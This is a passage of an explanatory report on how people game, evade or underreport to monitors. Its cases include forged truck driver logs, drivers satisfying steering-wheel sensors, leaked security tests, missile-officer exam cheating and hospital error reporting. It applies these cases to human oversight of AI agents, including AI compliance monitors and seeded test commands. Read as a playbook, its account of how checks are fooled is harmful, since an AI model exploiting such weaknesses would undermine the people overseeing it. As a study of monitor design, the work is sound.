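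| Crowding out | People withdraw effort that they used to give willingly, especially where relationships are personal | Willing effort may not come back |

The explanations for gaming differ most on whether better monitoring would fix it. If only deterrence matters, a more accurate monitor solves the problem. In the several-task model, scoring some steps accurately is not enough, because even a perfect measure of one task can draw effort away from another. For instance, a truck driver whose working hours are accurately recorded may speed to make up time. If monitoring strongly crowds out people's own motivation to be careful, even an accurate monitor that covers every task could reduce the care they take.

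The hospital badge study gives some support to both deterrence and crowding out. Hand cleaning rose while the tracking lasted, so deterrence must have outweighed any resentment. In the few units that stopped tracking individuals, hand cleaning fell below its starting level. Crowding out can explain that drop, which simple deterrence does not predict, but this part of the evidence is weak.

An AI company could test whether engineers skimp on reviews because they are short of time or because they resent the monitor by giving some of them fewer commands to review while keeping the monitor on. If time was the problem, they should catch more of the dangerous commands planted as tests. If resentment was the problem, they would still do only what the monitor scored, even with time to spare.

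## What happened when truck drivers' hours were recorded automatically?

American trucking is an unusually well-documented case of machines checking whether people follow a safety rule. On 18 December 2017, the US government began requiring nearly all long-haul trucks to carry a device that logs the driver's hours. Many large trucking companies already used such devices, so researchers could use them as a comparison group. Drivers, employers and regulators have had nine years to respond to the requirement.

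Electronic logging devices, which are not AI, connect to a truck's engine and record when the truck is moving. They measure driving time but do not measure whether the driver is tired, careful or too close to the car in front.

### From paper logs to electronic ones

Federal rules have limited truckers' hours since the late 1930s. A driver hauling freight may drive for at most 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting work, and must then take 10 hours off. Working hours are also limited to 60 in seven days or 70 in eight, depending on the company's schedule. IIHS's *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books* (2016) explains that for decades drivers recorded their own hours in pencil, and some doctored the log to hide the extra ones. Levinson writes in *‘Data Driven’ Review* that employers and customers also got around the rules when the rules cost them money.

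An electronic log is harder to fake than a paper one. Under the federal specification, nobody can relabel time the device has recorded as driving, and any other edit must leave a trace that inspectors can see. The US Department of Transportation set out the requirement to use these devices in *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (Federal Register, 2015). It exempted some drivers, including those who need a log only a few days a month. The department forecast that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. Inspectors enforced the rule lightly at first and strictly from 1 April 2018.

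### Fewer hours violations, more unsafe driving

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, analysed four million roadside inspections and every federally recorded crash between January 2017 and September 2018. They compared how results changed at small carriers, or trucking companies, and at a control group of eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier. Anything that affected the whole industry, such as a hard winter, should have affected both groups.

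Carriers with a single truck, usually driven by its owner, had 43 per cent fewer hours violations after the rule, according to a University of Arkansas summary of the study. Their unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding, tailgating and hard braking, rose by 26 per cent. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen.

The researchers also published simpler before-and-after figures in a trade article, MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*

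| | One truck | Two to six trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections that found an intentional hours violation | Fell from 10.6% to 6.0% | Fell | Practically unchanged |
| Unsafe driving violations per week, 2017 to 2018 | Rose from 248 to 356 | Rose 18.6% | Rose 6.5% |
| Crashes per week, 2017 to 2018 | Rose 11.6% | Rose by a similar amount | Fell slightly, within the range of chance |

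Hours violations among single-truck carriers fell to 8.0 per cent of inspections under light enforcement, then to 6.0 per cent under strict enforcement, where they levelled off. The researchers suspect that some drivers still find it worth breaking the rule because inspections are so infrequent.

The way drivers are paid may explain the unsafe driving. Most of these drivers are paid by how much they haul, typically by the mile, so they earn less if they drive an hour less. Suppose a driver used to drive for 12 hours at 60 miles an hour, covering 720 miles, but wrote down 11 hours. With a device enforcing the 11-hour limit, the driver covers 660 miles and loses a twelfth of the day's pay. Driving at about 65.5 miles an hour would make up the loss, and the electronic log would look the same at either speed.

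Waiting at warehouses makes the problem worse because it counts against the 14-hour day. Drivers for small carriers often have to wait while workers load the trailer, whereas large carriers can leave a spare trailer to be filled and drive off with another. Drivers with paper logs could record a shorter wait than they had, but electronic logs prevent this, so drivers have to make up the time on the road.

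This displacement is what the theory of unmeasured tasks predicts. The rule may also have worked against its own purpose. Levy's *Labor Under Many Eyes* cites an industry survey in which 78 per cent of drivers said that since the rule they had felt more pressure to drive when they thought it better to stop. The survey was not representative, but the complaint makes sense because a tired driver who naps for an hour may lose an hour of the legal working day.

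### How well does the causal claim hold?

Other industry data seem to contradict the finding on speeding. Steve Bryan, the chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, told the trade magazine CCJ that speeding violations had fallen dramatically across the industry in the eight months after 1 April 2018, compared with the eight months before. This comparison has no control group, and the rule already applied for more than three months of the "before" period. The data also include large carriers, so speeding could have fallen overall while it rose among the smallest carriers.

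Bryan's explanation for the fall is compatible with displacement. Carriers often bought logging devices as part of larger systems that also report a truck's speed to the office, and Bryan thinks drivers slow down when the office can see how fast they are going. Drivers who own their company's only truck have no office monitoring their speed.

A more serious rival explanation is that the mix of drivers changed. Levy argues that the devices pushed out experienced drivers, who tend to have the best safety records, and opened jobs to younger, less safe ones. If a strong freight market also drew novices into one-truck businesses in 2018, unsafe driving could have risen even if no individual driver went faster. Scott and colleagues adjusted for the amount of freight, the number of registered carriers and the number of inspections, but these would not fully capture drivers' experience. The comparison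 group, eight of the country's largest carriers, is also an imperfect match for people who own one truck.

The lack of a fall in crashes is weaker evidence against the devices than it seems. American police record more than 400,000 crashes a year that involve large trucks, so preventing 1,844 would cut the total by less than half of one per cent. The reduction should have been larger among carriers that were new to the devices, but a study could still miss it. Reducing fatigue may also do little to prevent deaths. The University of Arkansas summary describes the link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes as fairly limited, and the link between unsafe driving and such crashes as much stronger. If that is right, even perfect compliance with the hours rules would have saved few lives.

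Later research supports the general idea that truckers adapt to enforcement. Liang (2023), in *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?*, found that a truck's accident rate rises sharply just after a roadside inspection, perhaps because drivers relax when they don't expect another stop soon. The government cannot confirm that the recording devices made roads safer, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*.

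There is strong evidence that the rule reduced recorded hours violations, which fell when it took effect and again when enforcement tightened, while hours violations at large carriers barely changed. The rule probably also led some drivers at small carriers to take more risks, since they had a clear motive and their unsafe-driving violations rose far more than those at large carriers. It is much less certain that the rule caused more crashes, and Scott and colleagues urged others to repeat the analysis.

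### A market in altered logs

Inspectors find many hours violations by reading the driver's log, so a driver with a well-forged log appears compliant. Forgery probably had little effect on the study's results, because reports of forged electronic logs seem to have been isolated until about 2024. By 2025, sales agents were phoning carriers to offer "ELD editing", according to Overdrive's *ELD tampering*. One company advertised that it would fix a logbook for $30 a week. When a caller asked if it could help a driver who needed an hour more than the daily limit, the company agreed at once.

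Jeremy Disbrow of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which represents inspectors and the industry, told Overdrive that a carrier that falsifies its drivers' logs usually tells them to get in touch when they run out of hours. The carrier then contacts a third party, often outside the US, which rewrites the record to remove the violations and leaves no sign of an edit. Some of these firms also forge supporting documents to match.

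Drivers may have little choice about tampering with their electronic logs. In Transport Topics' *CVSA to Enforce New ELD‑Tampering Out‑of‑Service Rule April 1*, Disbrow said that carriers sometimes force drivers to take part, and that drivers often tell inspectors they work 19 hours a day or more. Honest carriers can't match the prices of competitors whose drivers work 90 hours a week. The employer can therefore be behind the tampering, while the driver risks crashing and being caught.

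Some device makers appear to have helped carriers falsify their logs. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, alleged that some providers let carriers phone a support line to erase driving time while the truck was on the road (Lockridge, 2026, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*). Other devices made driving time look shorter by producing logs that showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour.

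A convincing false log is harder to detect, and inspectors have to compare it with evidence from outside the device. *ELD-tampering out-of-service orders* (Dills, 2026) describes a driver whose log showed a day off in Arizona. A fuel receipt put the driver in Missouri that day, more than 1,000 miles away. Someone had shifted the log by three days, which hid almost 21 hours of driving.

### How officials responded

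Until December 2025, makers of electronic logging devices (ELDs) only had to certify that their own devices met the specification. The regulator did not test each one, and firms whose devices it banned could return under a new name. CCJ's *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting after logs-tampering craze* (2025) reports that officials now verify a maker's contact details and technical specifications and check each application against the list of banned devices. Makers still certify their own devices, but the American Trucking Associations, an industry group, wants independent certification.

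Banning one device may not remove the software that makes the forgery possible. Wilkens (2026), in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*, reports that dozens of registered devices may run on the same platforms. In November 2026 the regulator removed 133 devices from its list, the most it had ever removed at once. It revoked 121, and providers withdrew the other 12.

Until 1 April 2026, roadside inspectors could order a driver off the road for a false log only if they could prove that the true hours would have put the driver over the limit at that moment. They could not prove this when someone had invented several days of the record, so more extensive falsification made an order less likely. Since that date, proof of tampering has been enough for an automatic order to stop driving for 10 hours.

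The order stops the driver for no longer than the rest the driver should have taken anyway, and it applies even if the carrier arranged the forgery. The carrier loses the use of the truck for those hours, and tampering is a crime in some jurisdictions. Whether these penalties deter carriers depends mostly on how often inspectors catch tampering.

The first large test came during a three-day inspection campaign across North America in May 2026. Inspectors checked 53,271 drivers and issued 146 orders for tampering, about one for every 365 drivers, according to Overdrive's *Brakes, tires, no medical card among top Roadcheck violations*. They issued another 266 orders for ordinary false logs, in which they could still work out the true hours, and 929 for other hours violations.

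The true rate of tampering is almost certainly higher than one in 365. Inspectors had mixed success in spotting altered logs. They had also announced the inspection dates and the focus on tampering months earlier, so carriers had time to keep their worst offenders off the road.

The inspectors' alliance has since compared carriers that inspectors cited for tampering with those they did not. Lockridge (2026) reports in *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* that the cited carriers' estimated crash rate was 55.7 per cent higher. Inspectors also ordered 7.31 per cent of the cited carriers' drivers off the road, compared with 3.42 per cent at other carriers, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA study links ELD tampering to higher crash rates and OOS violations* (2026). The alliance stresses that this is only an association. A carrier that forges logs may also skimp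 on brakes and training, so we can't tell from these figures how many crashes the extra hours caused. Forged logs do seem to be a useful warning about the rest of a carrier's safety.

### From truck drivers to engineers

An engineer whose reviews take longer under an AI monitor, but whose deadlines stay the same, would face the same time pressure as the drivers. An AI monitor could cover more of the job than a logging device does, leaving fewer unmonitored tasks where the engineer could make up the time. Each expansion of monitoring may meet resistance, though. Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals* reports that when the study of the devices came out, the owner-operators' research foundation worried that safety advocates would use it to argue for speed limiters.

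The altered logs show the risk of letting a company choose its own monitor. A carrier picks its own logging device, pays the provider and profits from a clean record. An AI company that had to show a regulator its engineers' compliance scores would be in a similar position, and a supplier might win the company's business by offering a lenient monitor. Managers who want to release a product on time could have more reason to alter the scores than the engineers do.

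A study in the first year of automatic recording would have found a large improvement in recorded hours and little sign of organised forgery, which seems to have become common only six or seven years later. Similarly, an AI company that tested its monitor for a few months and found no tampering would have learned little about how staff and managers will behave once they know the system well.

The effects are unlikely to be the same size at AI companies. Engineers usually earn a salary, so a slower review doesn't cost them a day's pay, although a missed deadline may hurt them in other ways. Trucking also has thousands of small firms that compete on price, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI. And a device can measure driving time exactly, but no monitor can measure exactly how carefully someone reviews work.

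Displacement was also easier to detect in trucking than it would be in an AI company. Police record speeding and crashes whatever the carrier's log contains, and a truck driven secretly still has to stop for fuel, which leaves a receipt. No outside authority tracks whether an engineer skims the agent's code, and the company owns most of the records that could reveal it.

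## How do people pass the check without doing the work?

A trucking company that alters a driver's log may be caught because of the forgery, but people can also pass a check without altering anything. Drivers of partly automated cars learned how the car's attention reminders worked, guards at a nuclear weapons plant saw the plan for a mock attack the day before it, and missile officers sent each other exam answers by phone. Only the drivers were monitored automatically, by a simple sensor rather than AI. The guards and officers took tests that other people had designed.

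### Learning what the monitor reacts to

A partly automated car keeps to its lane and slows down for traffic, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The car checks whether the driver is paying attention. No car on the market can measure attention directly, so carmakers use proxies such as hands on the wheel or eyes on the road.

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) lent a Tesla for a month to each of 14 people who had never used a partly automated car. When a sensor in the steering wheel detected no hands for a while, a silent reminder appeared on the screen. If the driver did not respond, the car added sounds, then slowed down and locked the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

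| Week | First reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drivers learned to respond before a reminder escalated, and escalated warnings fell by 64 per cent. A carmaker that tracked only those warnings would have missed that drivers also triggered more reminders. In the seconds around a first reminder, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first, and drivers looked away from the road more.

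The study was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The researchers analysed video only from around the reminders, so they could not say how attentive people were the rest of the time. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 2024, describes a companion study that partly fills this gap. Ian Reagan and colleagues at IIHS studied 29 people who each drove a Volvo for four weeks. The drivers ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the automation on than with it off.

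Two of the three groups in the Volvo study became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, whose cars had updated reminders, did not, but it was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout. The researchers had recruited that group differently, so Reagan could not say whether the updates made any difference.

Some of the Tesla drivers were clearly gaming the monitor. A driver who looks up from a phone just in time to answer a reminder, then goes back to the phone, improves only the record. Others may only have been learning to use the car. Where the video showed the driver's hands, about half of the first reminders appeared while at least one hand was already on the wheel, as did eight of the nine lockouts with usable video. These were false flags under the car's own rule, although a hand on the wheel does not prove that the driver was watching the road.

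The false alerts may have encouraged drivers to let go of the wheel. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 per cent of alerts in the first week, but 43 per cent by the fourth. A driver has less reason to keep holding the wheel if doing so does not prevent alerts and each alert takes about three seconds to deal with. Growing trust in the automation could also explain the change.

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, saw the results as ordinary learning. He thought drivers who learn that paying attention means satisfying a sensor every few seconds will do exactly that. This makes it unfair to blame every driver, but the record is no more reliable. The same would apply to an engineer who innocently learned which written reasons score well.

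It is unclear whether the drivers became less safe. Longer lapses of attention are more likely to end in a crash, so many short ones could be safer than a few long ones. But IIHS points out that lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use. Better monitoring might help, but most cars lacked it at the time. Fortune (2024) reports that only one of the 14 partly automated systems IIHS rated in March 2024 earned an adequate rating for its safeguards.

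### Knowing when the test will come

The Y-12 plant in Tennessee makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. Its guards train by defending the site against mock attackers. Each live exercise cost $50,000 to $85,000 in the early 2000s, so the plant simulated most attacks on a computer and tested only some of them live. In June 2003, the computer predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of four attacks. When they won all four, the government's site manager became suspicious.

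The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. Both denied that this had affected what they did. The guards defeated all four attacks, but this doesn't prove that the two used what they had seen, because the simulations could have been wrong. The inspectors nevertheless concluded that nobody should rely on the results.

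They also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that since the mid-1980s managers had been passing on secret details of exercises, such as which building and wall the attackers would target. Some said managers had replaced less prepared guards with better ones before a test. Nobody could produce supporting documents, and two accused employees denied it.

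The two employees said guards could mistake ordinary preparation for a leak, because training and tests both concentrated on the site's weakest points. This could explain why guards practised at the right building, but not why, according to the testimony, managers told guards the exact number of attackers about three weeks before one exercise.

Wackenhut, the company that supplied the guards, helped plan the tests and earned a fee that depended on its performance. The plant had a similar problem in 2012, when federal inspectors came to test the guards' knowledge after a real break-in. The night before the test, an inspector found a copy in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him. Many of the guards and their supervisors already had the questions and answers.

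The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) found that inspectors had asked the plant's main contractor to check the test's accuracy, partly because local federal officials often lacked the expertise. The contractor forwarded the test to the guard company, where an officer circulated it as study material. Everyone at the guard company said they had not meant to cheat, but the inspector general doubted this because the document was clearly labelled as a test.

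An AI company could face the same difficulty. A realistic seeded test needs dangerous commands that look like normal work, and the people best able to write those commands may be close colleagues of the engineers who will review them. Examiners can also be too friendly with the people they test. The Center for Public Integrity reported that examiners warned the Energy Secretary's guards before tests in 2011 and 2012 and drilled them on the correct answers.

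Managers can leak the timing of a test they didn't design. In February 2004, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American air passengers, sent undercover testers to the airport in Jackson, Mississippi. According to the Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General's *TSA's Management of Aviation Security Activities at Jackson-Evers International* (2008), managers had warned the screeners. They told some only to be vigilant, but told others the likely time of the test and what the testers would carry. The screeners passed the tests at the passenger checkpoints.

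Jackson's managers knew that testers were nearby, because two smaller airports they oversaw had faced tests on the previous two days. They suggested that gossip between airports or well-meant training could explain the warnings. The inspector general rejected both explanations and concluded that the managers had feared looking bad.

The inspectors also visited five other airports, which makes this the only one of the test-leak inquiries with a comparison group. Nearly all the staff they spoke to there said they had received no warning. Managers said they wanted honest results and used failures to improve training, not to punish people. One asked for tests at two more of the airports under his control. Managers had a reason to say this to an inspector, but the screeners' accounts support them. The inspector general concluded that warnings were not widespread.

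In a separate incident in April 2006, a TSA office emailed 388 employees a description of undercover testers and their methods. The inspector general was running the tests and had 11 more airports to visit. A senior official recalled the email within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had already received it. When Congress took up the incident in November 2007, the agency's head testified that "there is no tip off and no cheating" (TSA, 2007).

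The Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) disputed TSA's explanation for an employee's email warning of covert tests. TSA said that airport police had spread the warning first, that the tests concerned the airports' operations and not its own, and that the employee thought the testers might be impostors. The inspector general noted that nobody had alerted the police or the FBI to any impostors. An honest mistake could explain the email, but it less easily explains why the senior officials who knew about it never told the testers. The investigation did not show that the warning changed the result of any test.

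### When only a perfect score will do

Officers who operated nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana took an exam every month. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but they felt they had to score 100 per cent every time. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said at a briefing that exam scores had sometimes been the only factor in who was promoted (Defense Department, 2014).

Investigators looked into 100 officers for cheating or staying silent about it, and found no case against nine of them. The base had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014), so nearly half were involved in some way. Four officers were at the centre of the cheating, and messages on their colleagues' phones suggested that it had gone on for about two years.

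Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the missile force, said none of the officers needed the answers to pass. A retest of the whole force gives this some support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 95.6 per cent of 472 officers passed, in line with earlier results. But most of them served at other bases, so the overall pass rate shows little about Malmstrom.

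Competent people might cheat if they are expected to get perfect scores. Suppose a monthly exam has 30 questions and an officer has a 98 per cent chance of answering each one correctly. The officer's probability of scoring at least 90 per cent is about 0.997, but the probability of a perfect score is only 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. The probability of 12 perfect scores in a year is less than one in a thousand. If commanders expect perfection every month, nearly every honest officer will disappoint them within a year. Each officer who cheats also makes an honest score of 97 per cent look worse.

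The Air Force found that no commander had taken part in the cheating or known about its specific forms. But it said in its report that leaders had sent "conflicting messages" by demanding high scores while tacitly condoning rule-bending, according to the Observer-Reporter. Nine of those leaders lost their posts and the wing commander resigned. Wilson said that fear of failure had kept officers from identifying and correcting their weaknesses. The exams had therefore stopped showing officers what they didn't yet know, which is one of the most useful things a test can do.

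### Resisting and cooperating at once

Workers can also make a standard harder to meet by trying to keep up with it. Sum, Shi and Fox (2025), in *It's Always a Losing Game*, analysed 200 Reddit posts about workplace surveillance and interviewed ten people. One post described employers who compare each worker's speed with the average and discipline the slower ones. Workers sacrifice quality and safety to go faster, which raises the average everyone has to match. People who post about surveillance are likely to be unhappy with it, so the study is better evidence of how this happens than of how often it does.

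The same staff can both cooperate with a monitor and resist it. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of research among Amazon warehouse workers, including 16 interviews. Scanners and software track how many items each worker handles in an hour, and those who fall below the required rate risk losing their jobs. Workers said the rate was more than 200 an hour for new staff who fetch items from the shelves, and 420 in the busiest seasons.

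Amazon workers respond to tracking with what they call "tricks". Cheon and Erickson compare these to the games that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where workers made tedious work bearable by competing to beat their quotas. Winning satisfied the workers and earned the company more money. Most of the tricks that the Amazon workers shared likewise helped keep their rates high, as management wanted, so the researchers thought the company was unlikely to stop them. The same worker could resent the tracking, look for ways around it and still try hard to meet its targets.

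Some workers also have to correct the record to make it fair. One worker who trained colleagues had to enter a code by hand, because the system would otherwise have shown no work. A manager who saw only the data might find it hard to tell an honest correction from a dishonest one.

The researchers found their interviewees in online groups where workers swap advice, so these workers may have known more tricks than most. The monitoring also measured productivity. A higher productivity rate usually benefits the company even when workers use tricks, because the items still go out to customers, but a higher compliance score benefits it only if the reviews also improve.

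### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, people knew something about the check in advance: when a reminder would escalate, where an attack would come, when testers would arrive or what the answers were. An AI monitor that scores every review removes one of these opportunities, because there is no test day to leak. But like the car, it gives staff constant practice at finding out what scores well, and colleagues can share what they learn. Seeded tests would have a similar weakness if the company reused a dangerous command.

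Managers often stood to gain from good results, as did the trucking companies that altered logs. Managers at Jackson leaked the test themselves, while those at Malmstrom only had to reward perfect scores. Nobody required Jackson's screeners to be perfect, so an impossible standard was not necessary for cheating. Evidence from the five other airports suggests that managers who could leak a test will often keep it secret, at least where failing it brings help instead of punishment.

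We cannot tell from these cases how common such behaviour is, because most of them became public only after someone got caught, often by luck. The warnings at Jackson became public more than two years later, after a newspaper published staff allegations. At Malmstrom, agents found exam material on officers' phones during a drug investigation. The Air Force's report said the cheating might otherwise have stayed hidden, according to Newstalk KGVO. Wilson said investigators had found no evidence of cheating at other missile bases, but they relied partly on asking officers to report it, and the officers had good reason to keep quiet.

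The finding that nearly 50 per cent of launch officers at Malmstrom were involved therefore comes from one base where investigators already knew there was cheating. The Tesla study avoids this problem because the researchers did not choose drivers for misbehaving and recorded all of them. But 14 volunteers are too few to give a reliable rate, even for drivers.

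## Does monitoring make staff report fewer errors and injuries?

The officers at Malmstrom were hiding cheating, but people also keep quiet about honest mistakes. An engineer who stops a destructive command just in time may leave a log that looks normal, so the company relies on the engineer to report the near miss.

An AI monitor checks for the problems its designers anticipated. Staff can notice others, such as an agent that has begun to word its requests strangely, a required step that makes no sense for some commands, or a colleague too tired to review anything. A compliance score would leave these out because none of them breaks a rule.

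Reviews of hospital records and reports of problems can identify largely different patients. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* compared adverse events (harm caused by medical care) found in patient records with incident reports, complaints and legal claims. Reviewers found adverse events in 441 patients, and 348 patients were the subject of at least one report. Only 16 patients were in both groups. Some reports about the other 332 reported patients may have concerned minor matters, but a patient or staff member had thought each problem worth reporting.

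### Reasons to stay silent and reasons to speak

Fear is the most obvious reason staff don't report errors and injuries. If compliance scores affect pay or promotion, an engineer who reports a near miss gives the employer evidence the monitor may have missed. Bonuses for low error or injury counts also discourage reporting, and when a whole team shares the bonus, an honest report costs colleagues money too. Staff who think the AI monitor reads everything may also assume it has already caught an event and see little reason to report it, even if the monitor never identified the event as a problem.

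Monitoring can also encourage staff to report mistakes. They have less reason to hide a mistake that will show up in the log anyway, and owning up looks better than getting caught. The log can also protect honest staff, since an engineer who followed the procedure and still let a bad command through can use it to show that the procedure was at fault.

Staff may have a reason to hide mistakes that an AI monitor can't see if the company also starts counting mistakes against them. Suppose an engineer's penalty for reporting a mistake is 3, in embarrassment and paperwork, and the penalty for getting caught hiding one is 40. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the average penalty for hiding a mistake is 4, so the engineer does better by reporting it. The company then installs an AI monitor and starts to count mistakes against people, which raises the penalty for reporting to 10. If the monitor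 catches a certain kind of mistake 80 per cent of the time, the average penalty for hiding one rises to 32, and the engineer still reports it. For mistakes the monitor can't see, the average penalty for hiding is still 4, so the engineer does better by hiding them.

The numbers are invented, and many people report mistakes because they want the problem fixed. But monitored staff could plausibly keep reporting the mistakes the monitor has already caught and stop reporting the ones the company wouldn't otherwise know about.

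### Bonuses and penalties

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, opens with this case, but the case does not prove that the bonuses stopped workers from reporting problems.

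GAO's review distinguishes rate-based programmes, which reward low numbers of reported injuries, from behaviour-based ones, which reward acts such as pointing out a hazard. It found only two studies that tested whether either type affects reporting, and neither found an effect. Only one covered rate-based bonuses, and it relied on nurses in two states estimating how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, which they may have misjudged. Three other studies found that injury rates fell under incentive programmes, but they did not measure reporting, so part of the fall could be due to workers hiding injuries.

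Several of the experts and officials GAO interviewed thought that rate-based bonuses discourage reporting. They expected the effect to be strongest when an injury is easy to hide, the reward is large, or one person's report costs the whole team its bonus. These are informed opinions, which are hard to check because researchers rarely have access to workers' medical records.

The evidence on penalties is slightly better. Morantz and Mas, whose work GAO cites, studied a large retail chain that tested workers for drugs after accidents. Workers could avoid the test by hiding an injury, and the study found signs that testing discouraged them from reporting minor ones.

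Of the policies GAO considered, AI compliance monitoring most resembles a demerit system, which disciplines workers for unsafe practices. Almost 70 per cent of American manufacturers had one in 2010, but GAO found no study of how these systems affect reporting. It suggested that the effect may depend on what triggers the penalty. Workers have a reason to hide injuries if reporting one leads to a warning, but a penalty for not wearing protective gear may not affect reporting. By the same reasoning, an AI company would discourage reporting less if it scored engineers on whether they opened the right files than if it lowered their scores for every near miss they reported.

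Pressure for low counts can also come from other companies, some of which ask manufacturers for their injury rates before signing a contract. Among manufacturers doing contract work, 38 per cent of those that had been asked had rate-based bonuses, compared with 13 per cent of those that had not. Large manufacturers are more likely to have these bonuses anyway, which may explain part of the gap.

### More recorded errors in better-led units

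GAO concluded that how employers manage safety affects reporting more than any single programme does. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) is the best-known evidence for this view. Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership to have fewer drug errors, but found that they had more errors on record.

The study covered eight units in two hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. The rate they found ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Staff separately rated their nurse managers and their units. Units that rated their manager's coaching higher tended to have higher detected error rates, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

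Edmondson argued that the number of detected errors depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. With one clear exception, the ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes another nurse who "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the more open units, managers talked about their own mistakes.

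The correlation between coaching and errors depended on how investigators learned of the errors, which supports this explanation. For errors they knew about only from voluntary reports, the correlation was 0.79. For errors they also found in the charts, it was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. If well-led units had simply made more mistakes, the correlation should have been similarly strong for errors found in the charts.

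However, the study covered only eight units, and only 55 per cent of the staff returned the survey. A direct measure of willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55 with the error rate, which did not meet the study's threshold for significance. Edmondson also acknowledged that the data could not separate the number of errors made from the number detected, so they do not show that open units were safer. The large differences between units in the same hospital do suggest that an AI monitor could affect reporting differently in two teams at the same company.

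### What machines find and staff leave out

Researchers can use automatic detection to check how many events staff report. *Detection of intraoperative incidents by electronic scanning of computerized anesthesia records* (Sanborn, Castro and colleagues, 1996) did this for 5,454 operations. A computer recorded each patient's blood pressure, heart rate, oxygen level and temperature every 15 seconds, then searched the records for readings outside set limits. Two senior anaesthetists removed false alarms and clinically unimportant cases, which left 434 incidents. Staff had reported 18 of them, or 4.1 per cent.

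Seven per cent of the patients who had an incident died in hospital, compared with 1.6 per cent of the others, although sicker patients were probably more likely to have incidents. The scan also found every incident that staff reported. If events can be defined this precisely for a computer, a company could lose all its voluntary reports of them and still learn almost as much about them.

Staff also report few of the events that reviewers find in patient records. In the study that found little overlap between records and reports, health professionals had reported 2 per cent of the adverse events. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* used a broader measure, whether American hospitals had recorded harm in any of their reporting or surveillance systems. The Office obtained answers about 266 events from October 2018, and hospitals had missed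 49 per cent of them, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). The figure in a 2012 report was 86 per cent, according to TechTarget.

In many cases, staff told the HHS Office of Inspector General that they had not considered an unrecorded event to be harm or that recording it was not standard practice, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly. Fear does not seem to be the main reason for underreporting, so an employer that finds few reports after installing an AI monitor should not assume that the monitor frightened people, as reporting may have been just as poor before.

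The anaesthetists might also have thought it pointless to report an event that the computer had already recorded. Sanborn and colleagues did not compare reporting before and after the computer arrived, so their result cannot show whether this happened.

### Air traffic controllers and the "snitch"

American air traffic control offers something closer to a before-and-after comparison. When a controller lets two aircraft get closer than the rules allow, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the system, calls it an operational error. In the mid-1980s, the FAA installed automatic error-detection software, which controllers called the "snitch", at its en route centres, the facilities that guide aircraft between airports.

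Recorded errors rose from 353 in 1982 to 1,888 in 1984, the year the software reached all the domestic centres, according to the FAA's *Profile of Operational Errors in the National Airspace System* (1988). They fell to 1,213 by 1987. The year 1982 was an unusual starting point because more than 12,000 controllers had gone on strike in August 1981. Many of the new cases were minor. In 96 per cent of the errors at the centres in 1987, the aircraft stayed more than 5,000 feet apart. The yearly totals combine errors caught by the software with errors reported by people, so we cannot tell from them whether controllers reported fewer errors themselves after the software arrived.

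AVweb's *Computer-Generated Safety Alerts*, an opinion piece for pilots, describes how controllers responded. Each alert went to a manager, who had to decide whether anyone was at fault. A controller found at fault left the position at once and could face retraining or eventually lose the job, so controllers had a strong incentive to argue that the pilot was responsible. They also kept aircraft further apart, which caused delays. If this account is right, the fall after 1984 could reflect safer work, controllers' success in blaming pilots, or both.

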